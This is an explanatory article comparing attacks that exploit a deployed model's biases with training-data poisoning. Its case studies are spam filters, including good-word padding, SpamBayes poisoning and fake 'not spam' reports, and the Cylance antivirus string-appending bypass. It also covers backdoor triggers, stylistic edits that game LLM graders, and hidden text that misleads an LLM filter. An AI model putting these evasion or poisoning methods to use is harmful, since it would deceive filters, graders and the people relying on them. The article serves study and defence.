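# Attacks on the integrity of model outputs: exploiting a deployed model's bias compared with poisoning its training

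## What the two attacks are and what they act on

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from messages that people have sorted, a malware detector from files that analysts have labelled, and a language model from large amounts of text. Someone who stands to gain from a wrong answer can therefore look for inputs that the finished model already gets wrong in their favour, without changing the model, or corrupt the training so that the model learns the mistake.

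A deployment-time bias attack targets a finished model. The attacker finds a bias, meaning a feature that sways the output although it should have no effect on the correct answer, and then adds that feature to inputs or picks inputs that already have it. A poisoning attack corrupts the model's training. Both attacks can produce the same visible result, such as a detector passing a malicious file as safe, but they differ in the access the attacker needs and in what the defender has to fix afterwards.

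### What an attacker can touch at each stage

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its error on a set of examples. In supervised learning, each example has a label, the answer the model should give. At deployment, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model receives new, unlabelled inputs.

Large language models have a longer training stage. Developers first pretrain the model on text collected mostly from the internet, then fine-tune it on model answers that people have written, and often train it further on human judgements of which answer is better. Different organisations may carry out different steps, and outsiders can reach several of these steps. Deployment is also more exposed, because many applications fetch documents or web pages while the model is answering. A person who can edit one of those pages can influence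 the model without sending it a message.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It lists six capabilities an attacker might have against a predictive system, and adds control of outside resources for generative systems.

| What the attacker controls | Stage | What this allows |
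|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training | Adding or altering examples |
| Labels | Training | Attaching wrong answers to examples |
| Weights | Training, or supply of a ready-made model | Changing the model directly, for instance by offering a doctored one for download |
| Source code | Training | Altering the learning algorithm or a software library it uses |
| Inputs | Deployment | Altering or choosing what the model judges |
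| Queries | Deployment | Submitting trial inputs and reading the answers |
| Outside resources | Deployment | Editing material that a language model reads while it answers |

(NIST's list has labels the other way round, as a limit on attackers who cannot set them. Those attackers can still attempt clean-label poisoning, in which they supply the examples and somebody else, unaware, labels them.)

To exploit a deployed model's bias, an attacker must control its inputs and usually needs to query it to learn what it responds to. Most poisoning attacks require control of the training data or the weights, and nothing afterwards. A backdoor attack requires control of both training and inputs, because the attacker plants a rule during training that changes the output only when a chosen trigger appears, and must then get that trigger into an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack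 in the literature requires control of both training data and deployment inputs.

What an attacker knows about a model is separate from what they can change. An attacker who cannot change the weights may still gain a lot from reading them. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, training data and settings. A black-box attacker sees only the model's responses to queries, and there are many gray-box positions in between.

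Training and deployment are not always separate stages. Sestito (2022), in *The Tactics Techniques of Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview for the security firm HiddenLayer, points out that many online services, including recommendation systems, spam filters and chatbots, retrain continually on what their users supply. An input to such a system may later become a training example, so a person with no special access has some control over the training data.

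### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security specialists describe the damage from an attack in terms of three properties. Integrity means that a model's outputs follow its intended objective and not an attacker's. Availability means that legitimate users get timely, usable service. Confidentiality, which much of the machine-learning literature calls privacy, means that training data, model weights and user data stay secret.

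Both attacks aim mainly at integrity. Under NIST's definition, an integrity violation occurs when a system performs badly against its own objective and its output fits the attacker's. An ordinary mistake meets only the first condition. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and writers disagree about whether that damages integrity or availability. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add another goal, misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain forbidden output. This is a different problem from a user mistaking a wrong answer for a right one.

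### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased in this sense, unlike one whose readings vary randomly around the right temperature.

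In machine learning, "bias" often refers to reliance on a misleading cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines this formally. A correlation is spurious if it links the answer to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a model that bases its decisions on a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut. The paper's running example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it can then misclassify a landbird on a beach.

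In law and ethics, bias is the unequal treatment of groups of people. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision disadvantages a person because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group.

The definition of bias given at the start, a systematic dependence of the output on something that should not affect the correct answer, is the one that suits a study of attacks. It covers misleading cues and unfairness to a group, which is one kind of wrongful dependence, but it leaves out some statistical bias. For example, an automatic grader that gives every essay one point too many is wrong on average, but a student can't exploit the error by adding something to an essay, because every essay gets the extra point anyway.

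Group bias can also be difficult to exploit because some traits are hard to change. An applicant can quickly add a claimed affiliation to a document, but cannot so easily change their age. For traits like age, an attacker has to choose which inputs to submit instead of editing them.

### How bias arises without an attacker

The simplest cause of a spurious correlation is a skewed sample. The way data is collected adds patterns of its own. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures in a dataset and signed them, the signature would predict the label perfectly. Steinmann and colleagues call this a sampling-induced correlation, and they include deliberate poisoning in the same category. The link between waterbirds and water is world-induced, meaning it would appear even in a perfect sample, so collecting more pictures in the same way would not remove it. Whether a correlation counts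 as spurious also depends on the task. When the task is to classify habitats, a model should rely on the background rather than the bird.

It is less obvious why a model would use the background when the bird is in full view. Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons:

- Training supplies images and labels, with no statement of what makes a waterbird a waterbird, so any route to the right label reduces the measured error.
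- If the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended features, training tends to settle on it. It can also win when the intended features are noisier in the data at hand.
- Very large models can memorise the few training pictures that break the pattern, and so avoid having to learn anything better from them.

Language models that score text acquire biases in a similar way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would like more. It covers five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers rewrote an answer to amplify it while keeping the rest of the content, then compared the model's ratings of the two versions. They traced the reliance on these features, which no attacker had introduced, to the training data of widely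 used reward models (models that supply the training signal for other models), and concluded that standard training magnifies small quirks in the data.

Developers can also add a bias by hand when they make an exception for a good reason. The antivirus product Cylance PROTECT used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and benign. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber reported a way to bypass it, in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and described a "peculiar bias towards a specific game". *How to Train Your AI*, by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, explains that the product contained a second model that whitelisted certain software, including popular games, supposedly because the main model raised too many false alarms. CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), also links the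 flaw to design choices for whitelisting. The exception, meant to protect harmless programs, had made the detector rely too heavily on a few details of a file, which anyone could copy into malware.

### One notation for both attacks

The following notation is made for this comparison and comes from no source. Let $x$ be an input and $s(x)$ the score the model gives it, with the sign chosen so that a higher score is what the attacker wants. For a malware author, $s$ might be the detector's estimate that a file is harmless. A cue $c$ is a feature that can go into an input without changing the correct answer, such as a phrase, a string or a claimed affiliation. Write $T_c(x)$ for the input after someone has added the cue. The model's bias toward $c$ is then the average change in its score:

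$$B(c) = E[s(T_c(x)) - s(x)]$$

The average covers only the inputs the attacker cares about. For the malware author, those are malicious files, so the cue's effect on harmless files is irrelevant.

Suppose a grader that marks out of ten gives four essays scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7. A student adds an impressive but empty phrase to each, and the scores become 6, 6, 8 and 8. The gains are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so $B(c)$ is 1.5. If success means any rise in the score, the attack's success rate is 100 per cent. If the pass mark is 7 and success means turning a fail into a pass, the rate is one in three, because only one of the three failing essays now passes. An attack success rate can't be interpreted without its criterion, and the criteria in the literature differ a good deal.

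The deployment-time attacker holds the model fixed and searches a set of feasible cues for one with a large $B(c)$. With only black-box access this means trial and error: submit inputs with and without the cue, and compare the scores. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, automate such a search against language models that grade answers, and they describe the known stylistic biases of these graders as an "attack surface". Their program tries edits of style and learns from the change in score after each one. That change is the quantity inside the brackets above, measured on one answer at a time. (The match is not exact. Their edits can pile up on the same answer, and the program learns which edit suits which question, whereas $B(c)$ is an average for a single cue.)

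For the poisoner, the training data are what varies. Let $D$ be the clean training set and $P$ a much smaller set of examples that the attacker adds, and let $s_D$ and $B_D$ be the score and the bias of a model trained on $D$. The poisoner wants a $P$ such that the model trained on $D \cup P$ has the desired error. What that error looks like depends on the kind of poisoning:

- In a backdoor attack, the poisoner chooses the trigger $c$ beforehand and wants $B_{D \cup P}(c)$ to be large, even if $B_D(c)$ was close to zero. On inputs without the trigger the new scores should stay near the old ones, so that nobody notices.
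- In targeted poisoning without a trigger, $s_{D \cup P}(x)$ is wrong for chosen inputs or a chosen group and remains accurate elsewhere. The attacker adds nothing to the input, so $B(c)$ does not describe the effect.
- In indiscriminate poisoning, the error rises in general.

An attacker who controls the weights can skip $P$ altogether and change $s$ directly.

A deployment-time attacker can therefore get no more than the largest $B_D(c)$ among the cues they can use. If the model has no useful bias, the attack fails. A backdoor poisoner can teach the model to respond to almost any cue, but must have access to its training.

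The definition requires that the cue leave the correct answer unchanged, and this condition can be hard to meet. A program is still malicious after a string is appended to it, but a clearer layout may improve an essay, which would then deserve a higher mark. Yang and colleagues restrict their program to edits that preserve meaning and start from answers that are already good, so that a gain is less likely to come from real improvement. Any such measurement still involves some judgement about what the correct score would be.

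### Reusable cues and perturbations computed for one input

Much of the best-known research on fooling models studies a different kind of attack. In a typical experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of an image classifier calculates a change to the pixels of one photograph that is too small for a person to see but makes the classifier name the wrong object. The change is calculated for that photograph and may not work on others.

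If $\delta$ stands for such a change, the attacker picks a new $\delta$ for every $x$. The average gain from doing so is always at least as large as the gain from the best single $\delta$ applied to everything:

$$E[\max_\delta (s(x+\delta) - s(x))] \ge \max_\delta E[s(x+\delta) - s(x)]$$

A model may fail under tailored changes to nearly every input even if no single cue has a large $B(c)$, so showing that tailored changes work does not prove that the model has an exploitable bias in the sense used here.

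Some cases fall in the middle. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, fixed patterns that cause errors when added to most images and that even carry over between different network designs. In their glossary, a "functional attack" is one optimised over a set of data instead of one data point. A universal perturbation counts as a cue, even though it may not look like one to a person.

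Reusability matters because attackers can use the same bypass repeatedly once someone has discovered it. The Cylance bypass worked on most of the known malicious files the researchers tried. The CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could use it on any program they had, since they only needed to append strings to the malware rather than rewrite it.

### "Bias attack" is not a standard category

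The March 2025 edition of NIST's index of attacks (Vassilev et al.) includes entries for evasion, prompt injection and several kinds of poisoning, but none for bias. Most deployment-time bias attacks would fall under evasion, the standard term for changing an input at deployment so that the model's output is wrong. NIST classifies the Cylance case as evasion.

Exploiting a deployed model's bias does not fit perfectly under evasion, for two reasons. First, evasion involves modifying an input, so it does not obviously cover an attacker who only selects inputs that the model is known to get wrong. Second, the index lists evasion only for predictive systems. The nearest entry for generative systems is prompt injection, which exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its own trusted instructions, but an essay padded to raise its score from an automatic grader contains no instruction.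 NIST allows that generative models can do predictive tasks, and a language model used as a grader is probably doing one, so evasion still seems the right heading.

NIST covers bias in a separate publication by Schwartz and colleagues, mainly as a source of harm to people and lost public trust. The attack taxonomy excludes flaws, such as plain inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. Although Vassilev is an author of both documents, the taxonomy has no separate entry for bias that somebody exploits on purpose.

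In 2022, Sestito proposed the term "statistical attack" for exploiting anomalies such as bias or drift, which is the loss of accuracy that occurs as the world comes to differ from the training data. Sestito could not place these attacks neatly at training time or at decision time. Bias is mostly a concern at training in a model that is trained once and then left alone, but it can be influenced at any moment in a model that keeps learning from its users. The term covers both attackers who discover an existing bias and those who introduce one by poisoning, so it is poorly suited to comparing the two.

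## Spam filters: one small model attacked both ways

Spam filters are vulnerable to both attacks, and the older filters are simple enough to work through by hand. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the start of the field to 2004, when researchers began to show that a few careful changes to an email could get it past a filter while keeping it readable.

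### How the filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter records how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats the words of a message as independent pieces of evidence (hence "naive"), so it can simply add them up:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{w} \ln\frac{P(w \mid \text{spam})}{P(w \mid \text{legit})}$$

The total is the natural logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and we count only the words that are present. A full version of the model also accounts for absent words. A message that scores above zero goes to the spam folder.

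In an invented example, the word "free" occurs in 20 per cent of spam and 2 per cent of legitimate mail, and "offer" in 10 per cent and 2 per cent. A message with both words scores ln 10 + ln 5 = 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91. This corresponds to odds of 50 to 1 that the message is spam, so the filter blocks it.

### Adding words to a message

The sender now adds three words that each occur in 1 per cent of spam and 5 per cent of legitimate mail. Each contributes ln 0.2 = −1.61, so together they contribute −4.83. The total falls to −0.92 and the message arrives, with its offer intact. (Two words would have left it at 0.69, still spam.)

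Such words really are more common in legitimate mail, but they count as a bias here because an advertisement is still an advertisement after they are added. In the notation used earlier, where a higher $s$ is better for the attacker, $s$ is this total with its sign reversed and $B(c)$ is 1.61 for each word. Because the total is a simple sum, adding a word gives the same gain in every message that lacks it. A spammer who has found a list of good words can therefore use it on any spam without tailoring it.

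### Adding messages to the training set

Suppose "meeting" occurs in 10 of the 1,000 spam messages the filter has learned from, and in 5 per cent of legitimate mail. Its contribution is ln(0.01/0.05) = −1.61, which makes it a good word. An attacker sends 100 messages containing it, and the recipient correctly marks them as spam. When the filter retrains, the word's rate in spam rises to 110/1,100 = 0.10, and its contribution becomes ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.69. This is clean-label poisoning because the attacker changed no labels.

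A colleague's email might contain "free" and three words like "meeting". Before the attack it scores 2.30 − 4.83 = −2.53 and arrives. If the 100 attack messages contained all three words but not "free", the same email now scores 2.21 + 2.08 = 4.29 and goes to the spam folder. ("Free" has slipped from 2.30 to 2.21 because it is missing from the new spam.)

The two attacks harm different people. When a padded spam message gets through, its recipient loses a little time, or money if the message was phishing, but the filter scores everyone else's mail as before. The sender also has to pad every new message. Poisoning harms people who have nothing to do with the attacker, such as a colleague whose ordinary email is blocked and the intended recipient, who may never learn it was sent.

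The poisoning also continues to work after the attacker stops, for as long as the 100 messages stay in the training data. Deleting them and retraining would restore the old score at once, but someone has to find them first. If nobody does, the filter would need to learn from another 1,375 ordinary spam messages before "meeting" became merely neutral again.

### Good words against Hotmail's spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add in practice. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. Like the naive Bayes filter, the maximum entropy filter adds up a weight for each word, but its training chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a level at which they wrongly blocked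 10 per cent of legitimate mail, and attributed this high rate partly to labelling errors. They counted an attack as successful if it got half of the currently blocked spam through.

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will get a message through. Adding random dictionary words made messages more likely to be blocked, because spammers had already been padding their messages this way and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. Very common English words helped only in large numbers. A message needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them, depending on the source of the list. Words that were frequent in news reports or online discussion groups and rare in spam worked much better. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed even fewer words.

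| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, with no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Testing until enough good words turn up | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Testing for the strongest words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The maximum entropy filter was better than naive Bayes by the usual measure, missing 31 per cent less spam, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could run tests. Its training had given some words very large weights, and the strongest good word alone supplied 63 per cent of what a typical blocked message needed to get through. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

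Whether 60,000 test messages is too many depends on how much spam the attacker can then deliver. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

Of the defences they considered, they found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the internet. It could also give inconsistent answers to make testing harder, but the spammer can repeat the tests and average the results, and the filter makes extra mistakes on real mail. In their trial, spammers drew on a list of 1,000 good words and added up to 100 to each message. This cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63 per cent, or 87 per cent with the strongest words, and left the maximum entropy filter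 blocking almost nothing. After retraining on a batch of mail that included the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the retrained filters were tested on the kind of padding they had just been trained on. A spammer would find new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than a spammer can find them.

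Retraining on padded spam also shifts the scores of its good words towards spam, as in the "meeting" example, whether or not the spammer intended it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed an earlier experiment and found that the poisoned filter had become too likely to classify mail as spam. The experimenters had proposed ignoring common words, or moving the score of any word that an outsider could easily guess towards neutral. In principle this works against both attacks, since a word that contributes nothing to the score is useless as padding and can't push a colleague's email into the spam folder. The filter also loses whatever real evidence those words carried.

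### Poisoning SpamBayes

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, turned the side effect into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an attacker could write the body of emails that the victim would later use for training, but that the attacker had little control over the headers and the victim would always label the emails as spam.

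SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Before smoothing for rare words, the score is the word's rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail, so "meeting" in the example would move from 0.17 to 0.67. The filter then combines the scores of the most informative words, at most 150 of them, into a score for the whole message. By default, it delivers messages that score up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam and labels the rest "unsure".

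Raising the score of one word in this system never lowers the score of a message, and including a word in an attack email does not change the score of any other word in it, so extra words can only help the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include every word, and one who knows which email to block does best to include the words of that email. Nelson and colleagues called the practical versions of these strategies a dictionary attack and a focused attack. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate poisoning, although it mostly affects legitimate mail, and the focused attack is targeted poisoning.

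Nelson and colleagues explain that a spammer may want legitimate mail blocked because a user who keeps losing real messages will switch the filter off and then see all the spam. For the focused attack, they imagine a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving rival bids.

The dictionary attack used either an English dictionary of about 98,000 words or the 90,000 commonest words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Usenet worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails added to a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later gave a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages:

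| Training data | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% attack emails, English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| 1% attack emails, Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| 1% attack emails, every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The last column deserves attention. The poisoned filters caught more spam than the clean one, so an administrator who tracked only the spam that got through would have seen an improvement. (Barreno and colleagues call missed spam an integrity failure and blocked mail an availability failure.)

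The 1 per cent figure also makes the attack look more impressive than it was, because it is a share of messages, not words. Each attack email contained tens of thousands of words. At 2 per cent of messages, the emails in the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this but did not examine whether a simple check on email size would stop the attack.

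The focused attack needs far fewer words and is harder to spot. In the 2008 experiments, 300 attack emails against a training set of 5,000 changed the classification of 60 per cent of the target messages, even when the attacker had guessed only 30 per cent of the target's words. A partial guess was enough because the guessed words rose sharply in score while the others fell only slightly. Success depends a good deal on the set-up. With half the words guessed, 100 attack emails against the same 5,000 messages caused the target to be misclassified 32 per cent of the time. Barreno and colleagues, again using about 1,000 messages and 1 per cent contamination, found that 94 per cent of targets ended up as spam or unsure when half the words were guessed.

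### Two defences for the training data

Nelson and colleagues' main defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before a new email enters the training set, the defender trains one filter with it and another without it, then compares them on a set of labelled messages. If the email makes the filter noticeably worse, the defender discards it. In the first trial, RONI caught every dictionary attack email and flagged no ordinary spam.

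In the larger 2010 trial, RONI again caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected about 3 per cent of harmless training messages. The share of legitimate mail that the filter delivered fell from 97 to 95 per cent, although the share of spam it caught rose from 80 to 87 per cent. Training took about a hundred times as long, with unoptimised code.

RONI did little against focused attacks. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack emails, and the filter still labeled 79 per cent of the targets as spam or unsure. RONI can detect only damage to the classification of messages like those in its quiz set, so it often misses a focused attack, which targets one message that hasn't arrived yet.

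RONI also conflicts with the defence against good words. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI may exclude a new kind of spam from training, even when a user has labelled it correctly, if it looks more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam. Spam padded with good words fits that description well, and Lowd and Meek's remedy depends on the filter learning from it quickly.

The other defence moved the thresholds and left the training data alone. Since a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, new thresholds might still separate them. The filter stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but even with 1 per cent contamination it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so the user had to sort it.

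### What later filters changed

Poisoning can also help spam get in. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an attack of this kind, and large webmail services gave spammers an easy way to carry it out by letting users report mistakes. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 legitimate messages, and accounts controlled by a spammer then report 100 messages containing "free" and "offer" as "not spam". The score of the original advertisement drops from 3.91 to 0.52. The deployment-time attack is now easier, because the spammer needs only one good word to get the advertisement through instead of three.

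Spammers do try this. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied fraudulent "not spam" reports at webmail providers, where spammers used bots to control many compromised accounts. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), drawing on experience fighting abuse at Google, counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

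One response was to limit the influence of any single user. Virus Bulletin's *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) describes training a personal filter for each user together with a global one. The personal filters learn unusual voting habits, including malicious ones, so the global filter reflects what most users agree on. Bursztein recommends capping or discounting the examples that each user contributes, comparing every newly trained filter with its predecessor on the same traffic, and refusing to launch one that fails on a fixed set of known attacks and normal mail. Unlike RONI, which tests every message, the last two steps test the finished filter once.

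Providers responded to padding by no longer relying on words alone. Bursztein lists a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier among the parts of Gmail's filter, and a spammer has to get past the combination. He also advises giving senders as little feedback as possible and limiting how often they can test, which makes the searches that Lowd and Meek measured harder. Researchers have found a way around such limits, at least in a demonstration. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a team evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a copy of its model and studying the copy.

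Other work changed how a filter weighs the text. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes filters that split an email into segments and learn from the collection, which makes it harder for harmless text in one place to cancel an advertisement in another. The same review reports that an algorithm called DeepWordBug reduced one deep-learning filter's accuracy on a standard spam dataset from 99 to 40 per cent by making small spelling changes to the most influential words. DeepWordBug chooses those words separately for each message, so the attack is closer to a tailored perturbation than to a reusable list.

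Good words also work against filters built from language models. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) found that words that had fooled an older type of classifier also fooled filters built from the early language models BERT and GPT-2. However, these filters processed at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so padding at the beginning could push the spam past the limit. The vulnerability therefore comes as much from the very short input window as from a learned bias. Tang and Li also report a "data poisoning" test, but it consisted of training on one dataset and testing on another, with no attacker involved.

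Spammers still use the idea, and now they often hide the added text from the reader. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, documents emails whose formatting makes irrelevant words invisible on screen but leaves them in the code that a filter processes. In one example, hidden text led GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to interpret a phishing email as an attempt to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action. Cisco Talos recommends stripping invisible text before the message reaches the filter. Blocking every email with hidden content would also block legitimate email, which uses the same formatting for tracking images and for layouts that adapt to screen size.

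## Malware detectors: a learned bias exploited and a bias planted

Altered malware still has to run, whereas a padded spam message only has to stay readable. Attackers can nevertheless pad a Windows program much as spammers pad an email, because the program can carry text and data that it never uses. Many detectors inspect the whole file before it runs, so they read these unused parts too. Outsiders can also get files into the training data, because antivirus companies often collect it from services that accept files from anyone.

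### How Cylance's antivirus scored a file

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a bypass of Cylance's antivirus that began with the product's log. The detailed version of the log gave each file a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The researchers then found the scoring code and the model inside the installed product and wrote a small program that ran them directly, which let them score any file and follow the calculation as it ran.

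The engine first turned a file into a list of about 7,000 numbers, its features. It compared the file's timestamp, for example, with 3,523 ranges of dates, and each range raised or lowered certain numbers in the list. A neural network then reduced the list to 256 numbers, to another 256, and finally to a single score. The engine then compared the file with a separate list of exceptions, made up of a few dozen known families of programs, and a close enough match overrode the network.

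Skylight Cyber first considered disguising malware as one of the exceptions, but a match depended on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change in a working program. The alternative was to look for a bias in the network that depended on a few easily changed features.

Strings, which are runs of readable text inside a program, such as error messages, fitted that description. The engine looked up every string of a file in a large table, and each match changed some of the features. Anyone can add text to the end of a file, whereas reducing the number of sections in a program takes work specific to that program. However, the table contained only hashes, short codes computed from the strings, so the researchers knew that strings mattered but not which ones.

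One entry in the exception list had the name of a popular online game, so the researchers guessed that the vendor had added the exception and later retrained the network to classify the game correctly. If so, the network might have learned to treat the game's strings as strong evidence that a file was harmless. The researchers bought the game, extracted its strings and added them to a modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. This raised the copy's score from −852 to +999 on a 2,000-point scale. They later cut the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings that appeared in the engine's table.

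The guess worked, but the explanation for it is still a conjecture. In an update that September, Skylight Cyber said strings from many other games worked just as well, which weakens the idea that one exception caused the bias. The network could have learned the bias from ordinary training data, if strings typical of games were common in harmless files and rare in malware.

### How often the bypass worked

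Several success rates for the bypass are in circulation. The press coverage included SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* and a commentary by Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*

| Source of the figure | Files tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten leading malware samples of May 2019 | 100% |
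| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files from online collections | 88.54% |
| SecurityWeek | The same 384 files | Over 83% |
| Loeb | Skylight Cyber's tests | 84% |
| CERT Coordination Center | Skylight Cyber's tests | About 85% |
| Cylance, as CERT reports it | Internal tests | 50% |

Skylight Cyber counted an attack as successful if the detector marked a malicious file as benign. The 88.54 per cent is 340 of the 384 files, whose average score after the change was 750. The researchers reached this rate by adding the strings more than once, so the slightly lower figures may describe a single copy. Cylance's 50 per cent is harder to interpret because CERT does not say which files the company tried or how it modified them. CERT considered the disagreement unimportant in practice, since an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

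### What the patch changed

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 without giving the vendor a chance to fix the flaw first, which Loeb called irresponsible. It withheld the name of the game and the strings until September. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the flaw but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. In Skylight Cyber's tests, however, the other components did not stop modified hacking tools from running on virtual machines that Cylance was protecting.

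BlackBerry's fix had three parts:

- The parser, which extracts the features from a file, gained controls that detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- The model gained a way to detect when certain features carried a disproportionate weight.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

On 6 September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported the results of a test by SE Labs, an outside firm the company had asked to check the fix. SE Labs altered widespread malware using Skylight Cyber's techniques and some others, and the updated CylancePROTECT, the enterprise edition, blocked every variation. The next day Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the enterprise one. Both statements can be true, in which case home users were still exposed when the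 working strings became public, seven weeks after the disclosure.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop those particular strings and make similar ones harder to find, but not to remove the weakness. It thought the method Skylight Cyber had used to recover the features would probably work on other products, and that the features Cylance kept "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT based this on the network's similarity to models that researchers had fooled in facial recognition and self-driving cars. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files might limit such attacks.

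Later research mostly supports CERT. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five automatic tools to modify real Windows malware while trying to preserve its behaviour. They produced nearly 78,000 altered files and report that 98 per cent of one set and 92 per cent of another evaded a standard research detector. The modifications may explain less of this evasion than the figures suggest, because the detector had recognised only 42 and 73 per cent of the malware in the two source collections before modification.

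An attack that evades one detector may fail against another. Košťál and Jureček cite one tool that evaded the same research detector 54 per cent of the time but commercial antivirus products only 2 per cent, and another whose developers report evasion rates above 90 per cent on two commercial products. Because these tools also tailor their changes to each file, their results show that program files can be altered in many ways, but not that every detector responds to a reusable cue like the game's strings. The Cylance figures describe a 2019 model, and Arctic Wolf (2025) has since bought the business, completing the purchase in February 2025.

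### How outsiders reach the training data

A detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, including a wide range of harmless ones. Few companies can collect that many alone, so companies get files from platforms that accept public submissions. The platform runs each file through a set of existing antivirus engines and passes on their verdicts, which the companies use as labels.

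Someone has already flooded such a platform with variants of one ransomware sample. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same compilation time and with code that was 74 to 98 per cent similar. Someone had used a program to generate them from a single original. Some variants could not run but were still classified as the same ransomware. The entry does not give a motive or identify any detector that learned something wrong from the files, so it shows only that such files can get onto the platform. AVID lists this case as poisoning during data preparation and the Cylance bypass as an adversarial example at deployment.

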